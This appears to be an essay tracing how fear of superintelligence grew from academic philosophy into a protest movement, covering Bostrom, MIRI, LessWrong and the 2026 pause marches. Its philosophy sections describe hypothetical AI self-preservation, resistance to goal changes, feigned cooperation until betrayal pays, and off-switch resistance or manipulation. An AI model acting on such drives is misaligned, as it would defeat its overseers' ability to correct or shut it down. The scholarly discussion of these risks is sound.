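# How a philosophical worry about superintelligence became a protest movement

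## The theory of scientific and intellectual movements

The idea that a machine far more capable than people could end humanity began as an argument among a few philosophers and mathematicians, and for decades it stayed mostly in their papers and books. On 21 November 2026 a crowd marched through central London to demand a pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* put the crowd at close to a thousand, most of them young, while Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds.

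Sociology offers one explanation of how the worry became a movement. Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, argued that new schools of thought rise in much the way protest movements do, with the help of high-status supporters, money, places to recruit and a message that suits their audience. The rival explanation is that improvements in AI itself persuaded people. Neither explanation settles whether the worry is correct.

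### Superintelligence, existential risk and alignment

A superintelligence is a machine intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, not just in one such as chess. Much of the worry concerns speed. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blog post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on this danger, describes an "intelligence explosion". In this scenario, a few insights quickly produce computers so much smarter than people that the computers' decisions determine nearly the whole future.

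An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second category includes futures where people survive but can never recover, for instance under a permanent tyranny. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. It can fail because the makers wrote down the wrong objective, which researchers call a failure of outer alignment, or because training produced a system that pursues a different objective from the one they wrote, a failure of inner alignment. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the technical field to philosophical writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later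 turned into five engineering problems.

### What counts as a movement

Frickel and Gross define a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a programme of research or thought while others in the same intellectual community resist it. Chemists refining an accepted method are therefore not a movement, even if they cooperate on a large scale, because nobody is resisting their work. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on their paper, classifies such work as "normal science", the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's term for routine research inside an accepted framework.

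The rest of the definition is looser. Participants share a more or less coherent programme, know that they share it, and organise. Their work is political even when it concerns only minor scholarly points, because any change in what a field studies moves jobs, attention and money from some people to others. Their aims vary widely. One group may want to put a neglected topic on the agenda, another to introduce a new method, and another to redraw the border between two disciplines. Every such movement has a beginning and an end.

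### Four conditions for success

Frickel and Gross offer four propositions about when these movements are likely to appear and succeed, other things being equal. A single exception therefore does not refute any of them.

A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals hold a grievance against the main tendencies of their day. Breaking with the mainstream endangers a career, so strategic gain alone cannot explain why anyone does it; they must also be dissatisfied with how things stand. Older scholars with secure positions can take the risk most easily, followed by well-connected younger ones. One of the paper's examples is Harold Garfinkel, who turned against Talcott Parsons, the dominant American sociological theorist of the mid-twentieth century. Parsons explained social order by norms that people absorb and then follow. Garfinkel wanted to know how people maintain order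 from moment to moment, and his opposition grew into ethnomethodology, the study of the methods ordinary people use to make sense of everyday life. He had been Parsons's doctoral student, so he was closer to the well-connected younger scholar than to the secure older one.

Grievances can also arise when new people enter a field. The philosopher Daniel Little, reviewing the theory in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, cites the women and African-American scholars who entered urban studies in the 1960s and found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their own experience.

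A movement needs resources as well as complaints. *R5* summarises these resources as money, opportunities to publish, jobs, prestige and organisation. Members need paid posts, eventually secure ones, to keep working on an unpopular programme. Prestige is scarce because a field can attend to only a few positions at a time, and a movement that offers its members some prestige has an advantage. Organisation means departments, networks and channels of communication, and much of it depends on lower-status members who run conferences, do the editing and produce the routine studies that make a programme look solid.

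People worried about AI were themselves studying the theory by July 2014, when MIRI published the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. In it, Frickel said that American universities began to create degree programmes in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. He was illustrating how new fields arrive in clusters, but the examples also fit the proposition on resources, since a degree programme brings salaries and students.

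The third proposition is that movements do better the more access they have to what sociologists call micromobilisation contexts, local settings where members have sustained contact with possible recruits. Frickel and Gross have in mind laboratories, conferences, research retreats and academic departments, especially those with graduate programmes, where a professor may see the same students every week for years. Little compares this with Charles Tilly's history of the Vendée, the region of western France that rose against the Revolution in 1793, where the reach of local networks also affected how far the cause could spread. The note-taker behind *R5* wonders whether departments still matter so much. The doubt is apt for AI, since *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community that sustains itself partly through web forums and career advising.

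The last element is framing, the way a movement presents a problem, its cause and its remedy. A frame resonates when it fits what an audience already cares about. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, treats frames as a form of public culture. Unlike an interpretation, which can stay in one person's head, a frame circulates, and groups fight "framing contests" over which one will prevail. Frickel and Gross hold that a movement's success depends on its members' work to make its ideas resonate within an intellectual field. Little takes an example from Fritz Ringer's history of German academics between the wars, among whom a few reactionary authors did well by expressing a pessimism that was already common.

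This work has four parts, and they shape one another:

- Intellectual self-concepts. Scholars have an idea of what type of thinker they are and like their work to match it. A programme that looks rigorous and mathematical will draw people who see themselves that way, and may put off a humanist.
- Collective identity. Members discuss, and often dispute, what the movement stands for and which ideas define it.
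- Stories of origin. Founders and turning points give newcomers a past to join and give the programme some legitimacy. Garfinkel supplied ethnomethodology with one when he recounted how he coined the word while studying the deliberations of jurors.
- Positioning against competitors. A movement has to show how it differs from the alternatives on offer. This seldom means outright war, because people want something positive to sign up to.

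### From intellectual movement to social movement

A social movement is sustained collective action by ordinary people to change society or policy, often through protest. Frickel and Gross built their theory partly from research on social movements, but they name four ways that scientific and intellectual movements differ from them.

Intellectual movements differ from social movements most plainly in scale. Social movements can span a nation, while intellectual movements have far fewer people, less money and less publicity. Their goals are also narrower. People outside sociology, for example, may not notice a change in how sociologists study conversation. Dissenting scholars mostly risk their professional reputations, whereas protesters in some countries risk their liberty or lives. As a result, intellectual movements advance through what the paper calls "mundane actions directed at contentious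 ends", such as a conference or an academic appointment.

The fourth difference is the background of the leaders. Leaders of social movements have often come from the middle classes and rarely from the social elite, while high-status intellectuals, the upper class of the intellectual world, tend to lead intellectual movements. The note-taker behind *R5* sees little point in this comparison because academic and social standing overlap. Frickel and Gross refine it by adding that they expect older intellectuals to lead intellectual movements with ties to a social movement, since older people can survive the damage that going political does to a career.

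The worry about superintelligence began on the intellectual side of all four contrasts and has been moving to the other side. Nine episodes mark the shift: the academic argument between 1965 and 2014; the online communities where the first believers gathered; the philanthropic money that gave them careers; the entry of machine learning researchers; the open letters of 2023 and 2025; the first street protests by the group PauseAI; the hunger strikes and direct action by the more confrontational group Stop AI; the resignation of Jacob Coxon from the AI company Anthropic; and the marches of 2026.

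The four propositions cover only part of that path, since they concern success within an intellectual field. Later sociologists have studied the links between intellectual and social movements. Frickel told MIRI that Mikaila Arthur had tried to explain how social movements outside the university bring about change inside it. He also described his own work on "shadow mobilization", his name for the part experts play within social movements. The AI case runs mostly in the opposite direction to Arthur's, from academic discussion to public protest.

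### Limits of the theory

Frickel and Gross set aside whether an idea is true. They follow the "strong programme" in the sociology of scientific knowledge, which uses social processes to explain how a belief comes to count as true, whatever its merits. Evidence that the worry about AI spread through donors and student clubs, or in spite of poverty and ridicule, would therefore not show whether the worry is correct. Frickel used climate change as an example, telling MIRI that deniers had organised first and had been tragically successful in blocking policy in the United States, though the scientists had the data and a theory to explain it. He considers new ideas "necessary but insufficient" to explain who wins.

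The propositions are also provisional. Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the interview, described them as "merely a starting point" drawn from the case studies then available, and Frickel agreed that the theory was still under development as a recipe for changing a field. Frickel also said that case studies give rich detail on one instance but reveal relatively little about wider forces. He wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, but had not yet worked out how to collect the data. The history of the worry about AI is one more case, so it can show the four conditions at work or one of them missing, but it cannot establish that movements in general need them.

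Little has a different complaint. Frickel and Gross promise a general theory but, he thinks, deliver generalisations about conditions that help or hinder movements, with only sketches of the underlying mechanisms. Knowing that resources make success more likely explains little about how a particular grant changed what a particular group of people did next. He does credit Frickel and Gross with studying movements that failed, which guards against mistaking features shared by successful movements for causes of their success. Their proposition on framing still risks circularity. If the only evidence that a frame resonated is that the movement grew, resonance can't explain the growth, so the proposition needs an independent measure of what the audience cared about beforehand.

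### The rival explanation and how to test it

On the rival account, people saw AI systems improve, and an argument that had sounded far-fetched no longer did. A description of PauseAI UK's growth by its director, Joseph Miller, supports this account. He told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that only two people came to the group's first protest in 2023 and that the group had since grown along "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI".

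The movement gained status and money years before any chatbot could hold a convincing conversation, which is evidence against the idea that its support came from technical progress. If it did, support should climb after leaps in what the systems can do and stay flat when only the budget or the list of famous backers grows. According to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012. Stephen Hawking and three other eminent scientists published a warning in April 2014, and Elon Musk later gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit created that May. Image recognition had improved sharply from 2012, but nothing in that progress resembled a superintelligence.

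Those backers' influence on engineers is less clear. When Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Eight years of institutes and endorsements had apparently not produced one, which fits the view that researchers were waiting for the systems themselves. But the proposition on framing could also explain the absence, since an agenda written for engineers might leave out extinction so that engineers would read it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had already recast the philosophers' concerns as faults to fix in software.

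Dates alone cannot show whether people worry about AI because of the technology itself or because of contact with others who worry, so comparing people at the same date may work better. Suppose two machine learning students know equally much about the latest systems, but only one attends a university with a club devoted to AI risk. If the technology itself is the cause, they should worry about equally. If contact matters, worry should be more common around the clubs, forums and fellowships. A fair test would have to record what the students believed before they joined, because clubs also attract people who are already worried.

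Progress in AI can explain why everyone began to talk about it, but it has more trouble explaining why some of those who watched it concluded that it should stop and others that it should speed up. Recruitment and framing can help explain that disagreement. Anthis and colleagues interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, before and after the surge in public interest. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. They also cite a study by Gilardi and colleagues that found four competing narratives in AI news, including existential risk and effective accelerationism, the view that development should go faster.

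Funding is easier to trace. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that over a decade wealthy technology donors put hundreds of millions of dollars into persuading elite institutions that AI might pose an existential risk, and that the spending trained people who went on to jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. This strongly supports the proposition on resources among elites, but Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, still saw a "massive awareness gap" among the general public in April 2026.

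Five months later, the gap seemed to close within a fortnight. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign over a few days in September, after news of rogue AI agents hacking companies and a warning about extinction from Jacob Coxon. Miller credited Coxon: "Suddenly the message clicks." Coxon's warning carried an insider's status, and the hacks were an unwelcome form of AI progress, but the two stories ran together, so the size of the surge doesn't show how much each contributed. Comparing daily sign-ups with the date of each story would help, as would observing a surge that followed a leap in capability with no prominent person to interpret it.

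## Superintelligence as a problem in academic philosophy, 1965 to 2014

The worry entered academic writing through I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been Alan Turing's chief statistician among the British codebreakers of the Second World War. Yet *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good believed that only better thinking could rescue people from dangers such as the nuclear arms race.

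### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat points out that people who quote the passage often drop this condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive before 2000.

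In an earlier essay, Good (1962) had put the idea in terms of cost. The main difficulty, he thought, was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would then produce the equivalent of a human baby, and spending a little more would produce a baby Newton. Its makers could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

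Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition does not guarantee it. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress could slow and level off even as each machine designs a better one. Good's answer was a guess that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, one at double the price might be ultraintelligent.

Others had already expected machines to take over. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, includes a 1951 passage in which Turing foresaw machines taking control at some stage. By the turn of the century the idea had a poor reputation, mostly because of its association with the "singularity", a point at which technological progress becomes too fast to comprehend. Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the singularity might bring human extinction, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil looked forward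 to it and dated it to 2045. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that the astronomer Martin Rees placed both men at the edge of the "visionary fringe" or beyond it, and compared their belief to the Rapture, the Christian expectation that the faithful will rise to heaven at the end of days.

### Existential risk as a category

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, began instead by asking what could destroy humanity, and then considered machines as one possible cause. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, and Bostrom argued that ordinary risk management fails against them because nobody can learn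 from a first mistake.

He ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the sudden forms of extinction, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone switches off. His example was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He put the overall chance of existential disaster at at least 25 per cent, which he called a subjective opinion.

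The paper also had a policy section, which has little in common with the demands of the marchers of 2026. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counted superintelligence as protective because it could help with other risks, such as nanotechnology, and like Good, he wanted it early. He did want public awareness to grow so that political debate about countermeasures could begin.

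### From intelligence to danger

A machine that can outthink everyone is a threat only if it has harmful goals or needs harmful means to achieve its goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) supplied this missing part of the argument with two theses.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. So a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

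Many people first object that such an intelligent machine would surely see that this behavior is silly or wicked. Bostrom's reply starts from David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and not be moved to act on any of them. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume, however. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could override them, a highly intelligent machine might never acquire them, or its workings might be too alien to contain anything like beliefs and desires.

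Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit called such a preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be a superb planner, and that a machine's power comes from its ability to plan.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described similar "basic drives" in 2008. Bostrom discusses five such goals:

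- Self-preservation. An agent that still exists next year can do more for its goal next year, so it has a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life.
- Keeping its goals. An agent whose final goal changes will stop working for the old one, which gives it a reason now to resist the change.
- Better reasoning. Clearer thinking usually makes for better plans, though not always. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, fixes itself there and digests part of its own brain.
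- Better technology. Efficient tools turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent wants.
- Resources. Matter and energy serve almost any project, and self-copying space probes would make each further supply cheap to collect.

A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have a reason to gather matter and energy without limit, and people are made of matter and might also try to stop it. It could cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded more digits. If it later expected to get more digits by destroying humanity, its conduct would change at once. Bostrom therefore warned against treating a machine's useful behaviour as a guarantee of safety.

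### Where the argument is open to attack

Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and does not establish how easy it would be to give a machine any particular goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, finds the same caution in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, which defends the thesis by relying on the idea that a machine "could be" programmed with overwhelming and stable final goals. An earlier post on the blog identified a third thesis, left implicit in the 2012 article, that is needed to get from its two stated theses to its conclusion about danger.

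Bostrom's argument that superintelligence is dangerous by default depends on which goals a machine is likely to have. He claims that a machine devoted to calculating digits of pi is probably easier to build than one with human values. That is plausible if programmers write the goal by hand, as he imagined. It is less obvious for systems that learn from enormous quantities of human writing, although these can also acquire goals their makers did not intend.

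Another dispute concerns what a superintelligence would be. Much of the early argument treats it as a single agent that always chooses whatever scores highest on its utility function, a measure of value. Burden observes that people, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously behave like this, so human-level intelligence does not require it. It is unclear whether superintelligence does. At Bostrom's own institute, Drexler (2019) criticised researchers in *Reframing Superintelligence* for using this abstraction, which began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He proposed thinking of general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services.

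The convergence argument needs only an agent that plans ahead for some lasting goal, so its defenders can concede that real systems will not be perfect maximisers. But an agent that plans less has a weaker incentive to survive and acquire resources. Bostrom also limited the thesis in other ways, noting for instance that an agent among equally powerful rivals may find no resources left to claim. The frightening version of the argument, in which one machine is far ahead of everyone, depends on the intelligence explosion.

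Bostrom argues that even a machine with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, may go on gathering resources. It can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep checking unless something gives it a reason to stop. Burden describes work by Nate Soares and colleagues on the problems with an off switch, using a machine that assigns a fixed value to being shut down. If that value is too low, the machine resists the switch, and if it is too high, the machine tries to make its overseers press it. If the value is set so that the machine is indifferent, it can take large risks and force a shutdown whenever they turn out badly. These results are about utility maximisers, so they persuade only people who accept that model.

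In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Salvador Pueyo criticises writers on superintelligence for treating a hostile machine as an engineering failure and leaving out politics. He imagines that engineers have solved alignment and that firms then compete under policies that leave markets alone. In this scenario, competition favours the firms that keep the most earnings, so firms that pay wages or dividends lose ground. Eventually even the owners of capital become redundant, and people could lose everything to machines that do what the market rewards.

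### Multiplying by the size of the future

A reader who finds the argument improbable still has to decide how much a small probability matters. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) calculates an answer. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there will be 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million, on average.

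He then allowed for minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, which raises the total to 10^52 lives, and assumed only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate is right. Even then, he wrote, reducing the risk by 10^-20, a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, is worth 10^20 lives. His own figures give 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30. This ten-billion-fold error does not change the conclusion, which may best illustrate why the method impressed some readers and alarmed others.

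Bostrom openly assumes in this calculation that lives have positive value, that their values add up, that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and that people who may never exist count as much as people alive today. Parfit had laid the groundwork in 1984 by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the largest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second would also prevent all later human history.

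The result is hard to ignore for anyone who already compares charities by lives saved. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on malaria nets could save a life. At that price, saving a hundred million lives would cost $500 billion. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

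Others distrusted the reasoning because it can make almost any speculation look urgent. If the future at stake is large enough, evidence about whether a risk is one in a thousand or one in a trillion hardly affects the conclusion, and an equally tiny chance that the precaution will backfire counts just as heavily against it. Bostrom acknowledged in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems. He also did not think the real chances were tiny, since the estimates he cited for total existential risk this century ran from 10 to 20 per cent. One of these came from an informal poll in which the median estimate for human extinction was 19 per cent, though he said the respondents were not necessarily representative.

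David Thorstad, a philosopher who was also working at Oxford, accepted the moral assumptions but disputed the calculation, arguing that a seemingly tiny cut in the overall risk of extinction requires an enormous cut in the risk per century. Humanity could go extinct in any century, and the 10^16 lives depend on its surviving ten million of them. To have even a 10^-8 chance of that, the risk per century must stay below about two in a million, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 20 per cent that many people worried about extinction assign to this century.

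The same reasoning lowers the expected benefit of a small cut in this century's risk. If every later century carries a 20 per cent chance of extinction, humanity can expect about four more centuries after this one, or four billion lives at the population Bostrom assumes. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 would then save 40 lives in expectation, instead of a hundred million.

The main way to defend the larger number is to suppose that the danger is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level, which Thorstad calls the Time of Perils Hypothesis. Bostrom gave reasons for believing something like it, arguing that a technologically mature civilisation with space colonies and superintelligent advice could foresee and prevent most disasters. The value of surviving this century thus depends heavily on superintelligence, or something as powerful, making later centuries safe.

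### Oxford and Cambridge

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and its subjects included existential threats from advanced AI. The institute gave this research paid posts and Oxford's prestige, and by 2015 the university was promoting it. In *Spreading the word about 'existential threat'*, an article for Oxford's website, Pickles called the institute a leading light in a fast-growing area of research. The university closed the institute in 2024.

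Rees, who was Astronomer Royal and one of the three founders of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gave it a different kind of authority. He had mocked the singularity in his book *Our Final Century*, but had also given civilisation only an even chance of surviving the present century without a collapse, so he could take the general danger seriously without accepting the futurists' timetable. The centre defined an existential risk on its website as a threat to the existence of the whole species, while Bostrom's broader definition also covers permanent stagnation.

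The deep learning boom began seven years after the Oxford institute was founded, so it cannot explain the founding, but it may have helped *Superintelligence*, the book that made the subject famous. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a magazine profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) suggested that the book drew a strong response partly because everyday technology had begun to show something like intelligent reasoning.

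### Whether status came before the complaint

In Frickel and Gross's first proposition, a movement depends on people with both status and a grievance. Good had the status in 1965, with a Cambridge doctorate and a distinguished war record. But his paper was mostly a theory of how the brain might work, he was not rebelling against anyone, and no movement formed around the paper.

In 2002 Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the dung fly than about existential risks, and in 2013 he counted academic papers to make a similar point. He was criticizing the priorities of universities in general, unlike Garfinkel, who disputed the leading theory in his own discipline.

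Bostrom's standing was modest when the 2002 paper appeared. He was in Yale's philosophy department, and the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which published the paper, was not a leading philosophy journal. He had presented the draft at a gathering of Foresight, a nanotechnology organisation, and then announced it in May 2001 on the mailing list of the Extropians, who were enthusiastic about transforming humanity through technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky was developing much of the same argument in parallel, outside any university.

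High-status support came later, and Bostrom's training helped him win it. Khatchadourian described his contribution as applying the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic thought. Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, two of the best-known moral philosophers alive at the time, considered *Superintelligence* an important work, and Stephen Hawking echoed its warning. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than anything before it. The proposition therefore fits the movement's growth better than its origin. Bostrom, who had the complaint, was closer to the well-connected younger scholar whom Frickel and Gross rank second, and eminent people supported the idea once he had made it respectable.

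This prestige came from moral philosophy and physics. The people who build AI were less impressed by it, and they also had something to lose. Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who ran his own company, took Bostrom to be arguing for heavy regulation and perhaps for restricting advanced work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

Good had a chance to warn computer scientists himself in 1998, when he was 82. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for a biography. Writing in the third person, he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper and said he now suspected that "survival" should be changed to "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. According to Barrat, nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony.

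## LessWrong and the online communities that recruited early believers

While Bostrom was writing philosophy papers about the danger of superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky was looking for people to work on it. Yudkowsky, an American who had not attended high school or university, found his first audience on mailing lists for transhumanists, people who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. One was the Extropians' list, where Bostrom announced his 2002 paper. Yudkowsky later ran his own list, SL4. The name was short for "shock level four", the top level of his scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate without alarm.

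### From hastening superintelligence to fearing it

In 2000 Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the nonprofit that later became MIRI, to bring about superintelligence as soon as possible. He did not worry much about how it would behave, because he assumed that a mind clever enough to discover what is right would also act on it.

Over the next few years he gave up that assumption, and so came to the position that Bostrom later set out as the orthogonality thesis. He still wanted a superintelligence, but only after someone had worked out how to make it "friendly", and the institute took up that problem.

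The institute still worked with the optimists. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford, which the institute ran as an annual conference until 2012. The institute became more pessimistic much later. By 2024 it had concluded that further AI development would lead to human extinction by default, and in 2025 Yudkowsky and the institute's president, Nate Soares, made that case to general readers in a book.

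### Reasoning first, machines second

According to the history of LessWrong on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical discussion, Yudkowsky was frustrated on SL4 by people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, then withdrew to do AI safety research himself. When the research went more slowly than he had hoped, he began to write about reasoning. He planned to teach the necessary habits of thought first, then find and train new researchers among the people who acquired them.

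Yudkowsky used a breast-screening example of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, to persuade readers that their intuitions needed training. Suppose 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers but wrongly flags 9.6 per cent of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, but so do about 950 of the 9,900 who are healthy. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or just under 8 per cent, which is far lower than most people guess.

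In November 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. There Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays known as the Sequences, mostly about errors of judgement and how to avoid them. In February 2009 he used the essays as the first content for LessWrong, a site where anyone could register, post, comment and vote. Posting opened to members that March, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, and at its peak the site had more than 15,000 page views a day. Yudkowsky's institute used the site to find staff and donors.

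The next recruiting tool was Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published in instalments from February 2010 until 2015. In the novel, Harry grows up with a scientist for a stepfather and studies magic by experiment. Yudkowsky included notes directing readers to LessWrong, and he also used the novel to ask for donations to the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches courses in rationality techniques.

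### Who joined, and by what route

A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered LessWrong's 2013 survey had discovered the site through Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Frickel and Gross list laboratories, conferences and graduate programmes as places where scientific and intellectual movements recruit, but nothing like online fiction. A reader could follow the story for months before meeting anyone who worried about AI.

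LessWrong brought people into effective altruism. In 2014, more effective altruists had first heard of the movement through LessWrong than through any other source, 31 per cent in one analysis and 39 per cent in another. By 2020 the share had fallen to 8.2 per cent, as other routes grew, including the university groups that donors supported.

The recruits were not typical of the general population. Of the 558 people who took the 2023 LessWrong survey, 75 per cent were cisgender men, 10 per cent were women and 79 per cent were non-Hispanic white. Most were between 25 and 35, had a degree and worked in computing, engineering or science. Two thirds were atheists. Their politics varied, with 32 per cent choosing "liberal", 25 per cent "libertarian" and 22 per cent "social democratic". Only 166 of the 540 who answered a question about earlier surveys had taken one, which suggests considerable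 turnover.

All these figures come from volunteers, and keen members are more likely to fill in a long questionnaire. The figures also cover only people who had already joined, so they don't distinguish members who arrived worried from those the essays persuaded. The earliest users came from transhumanist mailing lists, and most expected superintelligence before LessWrong existed. Readers who came for the Harry Potter fan fiction are more likely to have been persuaded by the essays.

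### From the website to the Bay Area

Around 2013 many core members stopped posting. LessWrong's history attributes this to the growth of the community around San Francisco Bay and to other projects that demanded their time. Many rationalists there moved into shared houses and met at workshops and each other's homes. Others followed Scott Alexander, one of the site's most popular contributors, to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. According to *ACX Survey Results 2024*, 5,981 people answered the reader survey of the blog's successor, Astral Codex Ten, more than ten times as many as had answered LessWrong's survey the year before.

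The physical community worked as Frickel and Gross expect a micromobilisation context to work, because people who shared a kitchen had sustained contact. Online forums brought together strangers from many countries, but people who gave up other careers for the cause often did so after moving near others who had done the same.

The site's decline also bears on the rival explanation that advances in AI spread the worry. If progress alone drew people in, activity on LessWrong should have risen between 2013 and 2017, when AI improved quickly and a program beat one of the world's best Go players (in 2016). Activity fell instead, and according to the EA Forum it recovered only after a full-time team relaunched the site on new software in late 2017. The decline is weak evidence about worry in general, because members had not lost interest in AI. Traffic depended on where the best-known writers were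 posting and whether anyone was paid to maintain the site.

### A conclusion for careful reasoners

LessWrong presented fear of superintelligence as a result of careful reasoning. Readers who had learned to distrust their intuitions about cancer test results could also learn to distrust the intuition that talk of extinction is silly. This appealed to programmers and mathematicians, who already took pride in following an argument where it led. It also made ridicule easier to bear, because holding a ridiculous-sounding belief might be a sign of having overcome a bias. But it made critics easier to dismiss, since if careful reasoning leads to worry, anyone who has heard the arguments and isn't worried must have made a mistake.

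Members came to express the worry as a number, "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring about an existential catastrophe. The arithmetic is the same as in the screening example. Someone who starts at 10 per cent and then sees evidence twice as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't moves from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent. Doctors get the screening figures by counting patients, but there are no such counts for AI catastrophe. The 10 per cent and the "twice as likely" are both personal judgements, and the 18 per cent is no more reliable than they are. Stating a number still lets two people see exactly how far they disagree.

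P(doom) also became a mark of identity. *AI Discourse Analyzed*, a study of what people write about AI on social media, used an AI system to sort about 740 influential accounts by the views in their posts. One of the study's five main groups is called "The High P(doom)ers".

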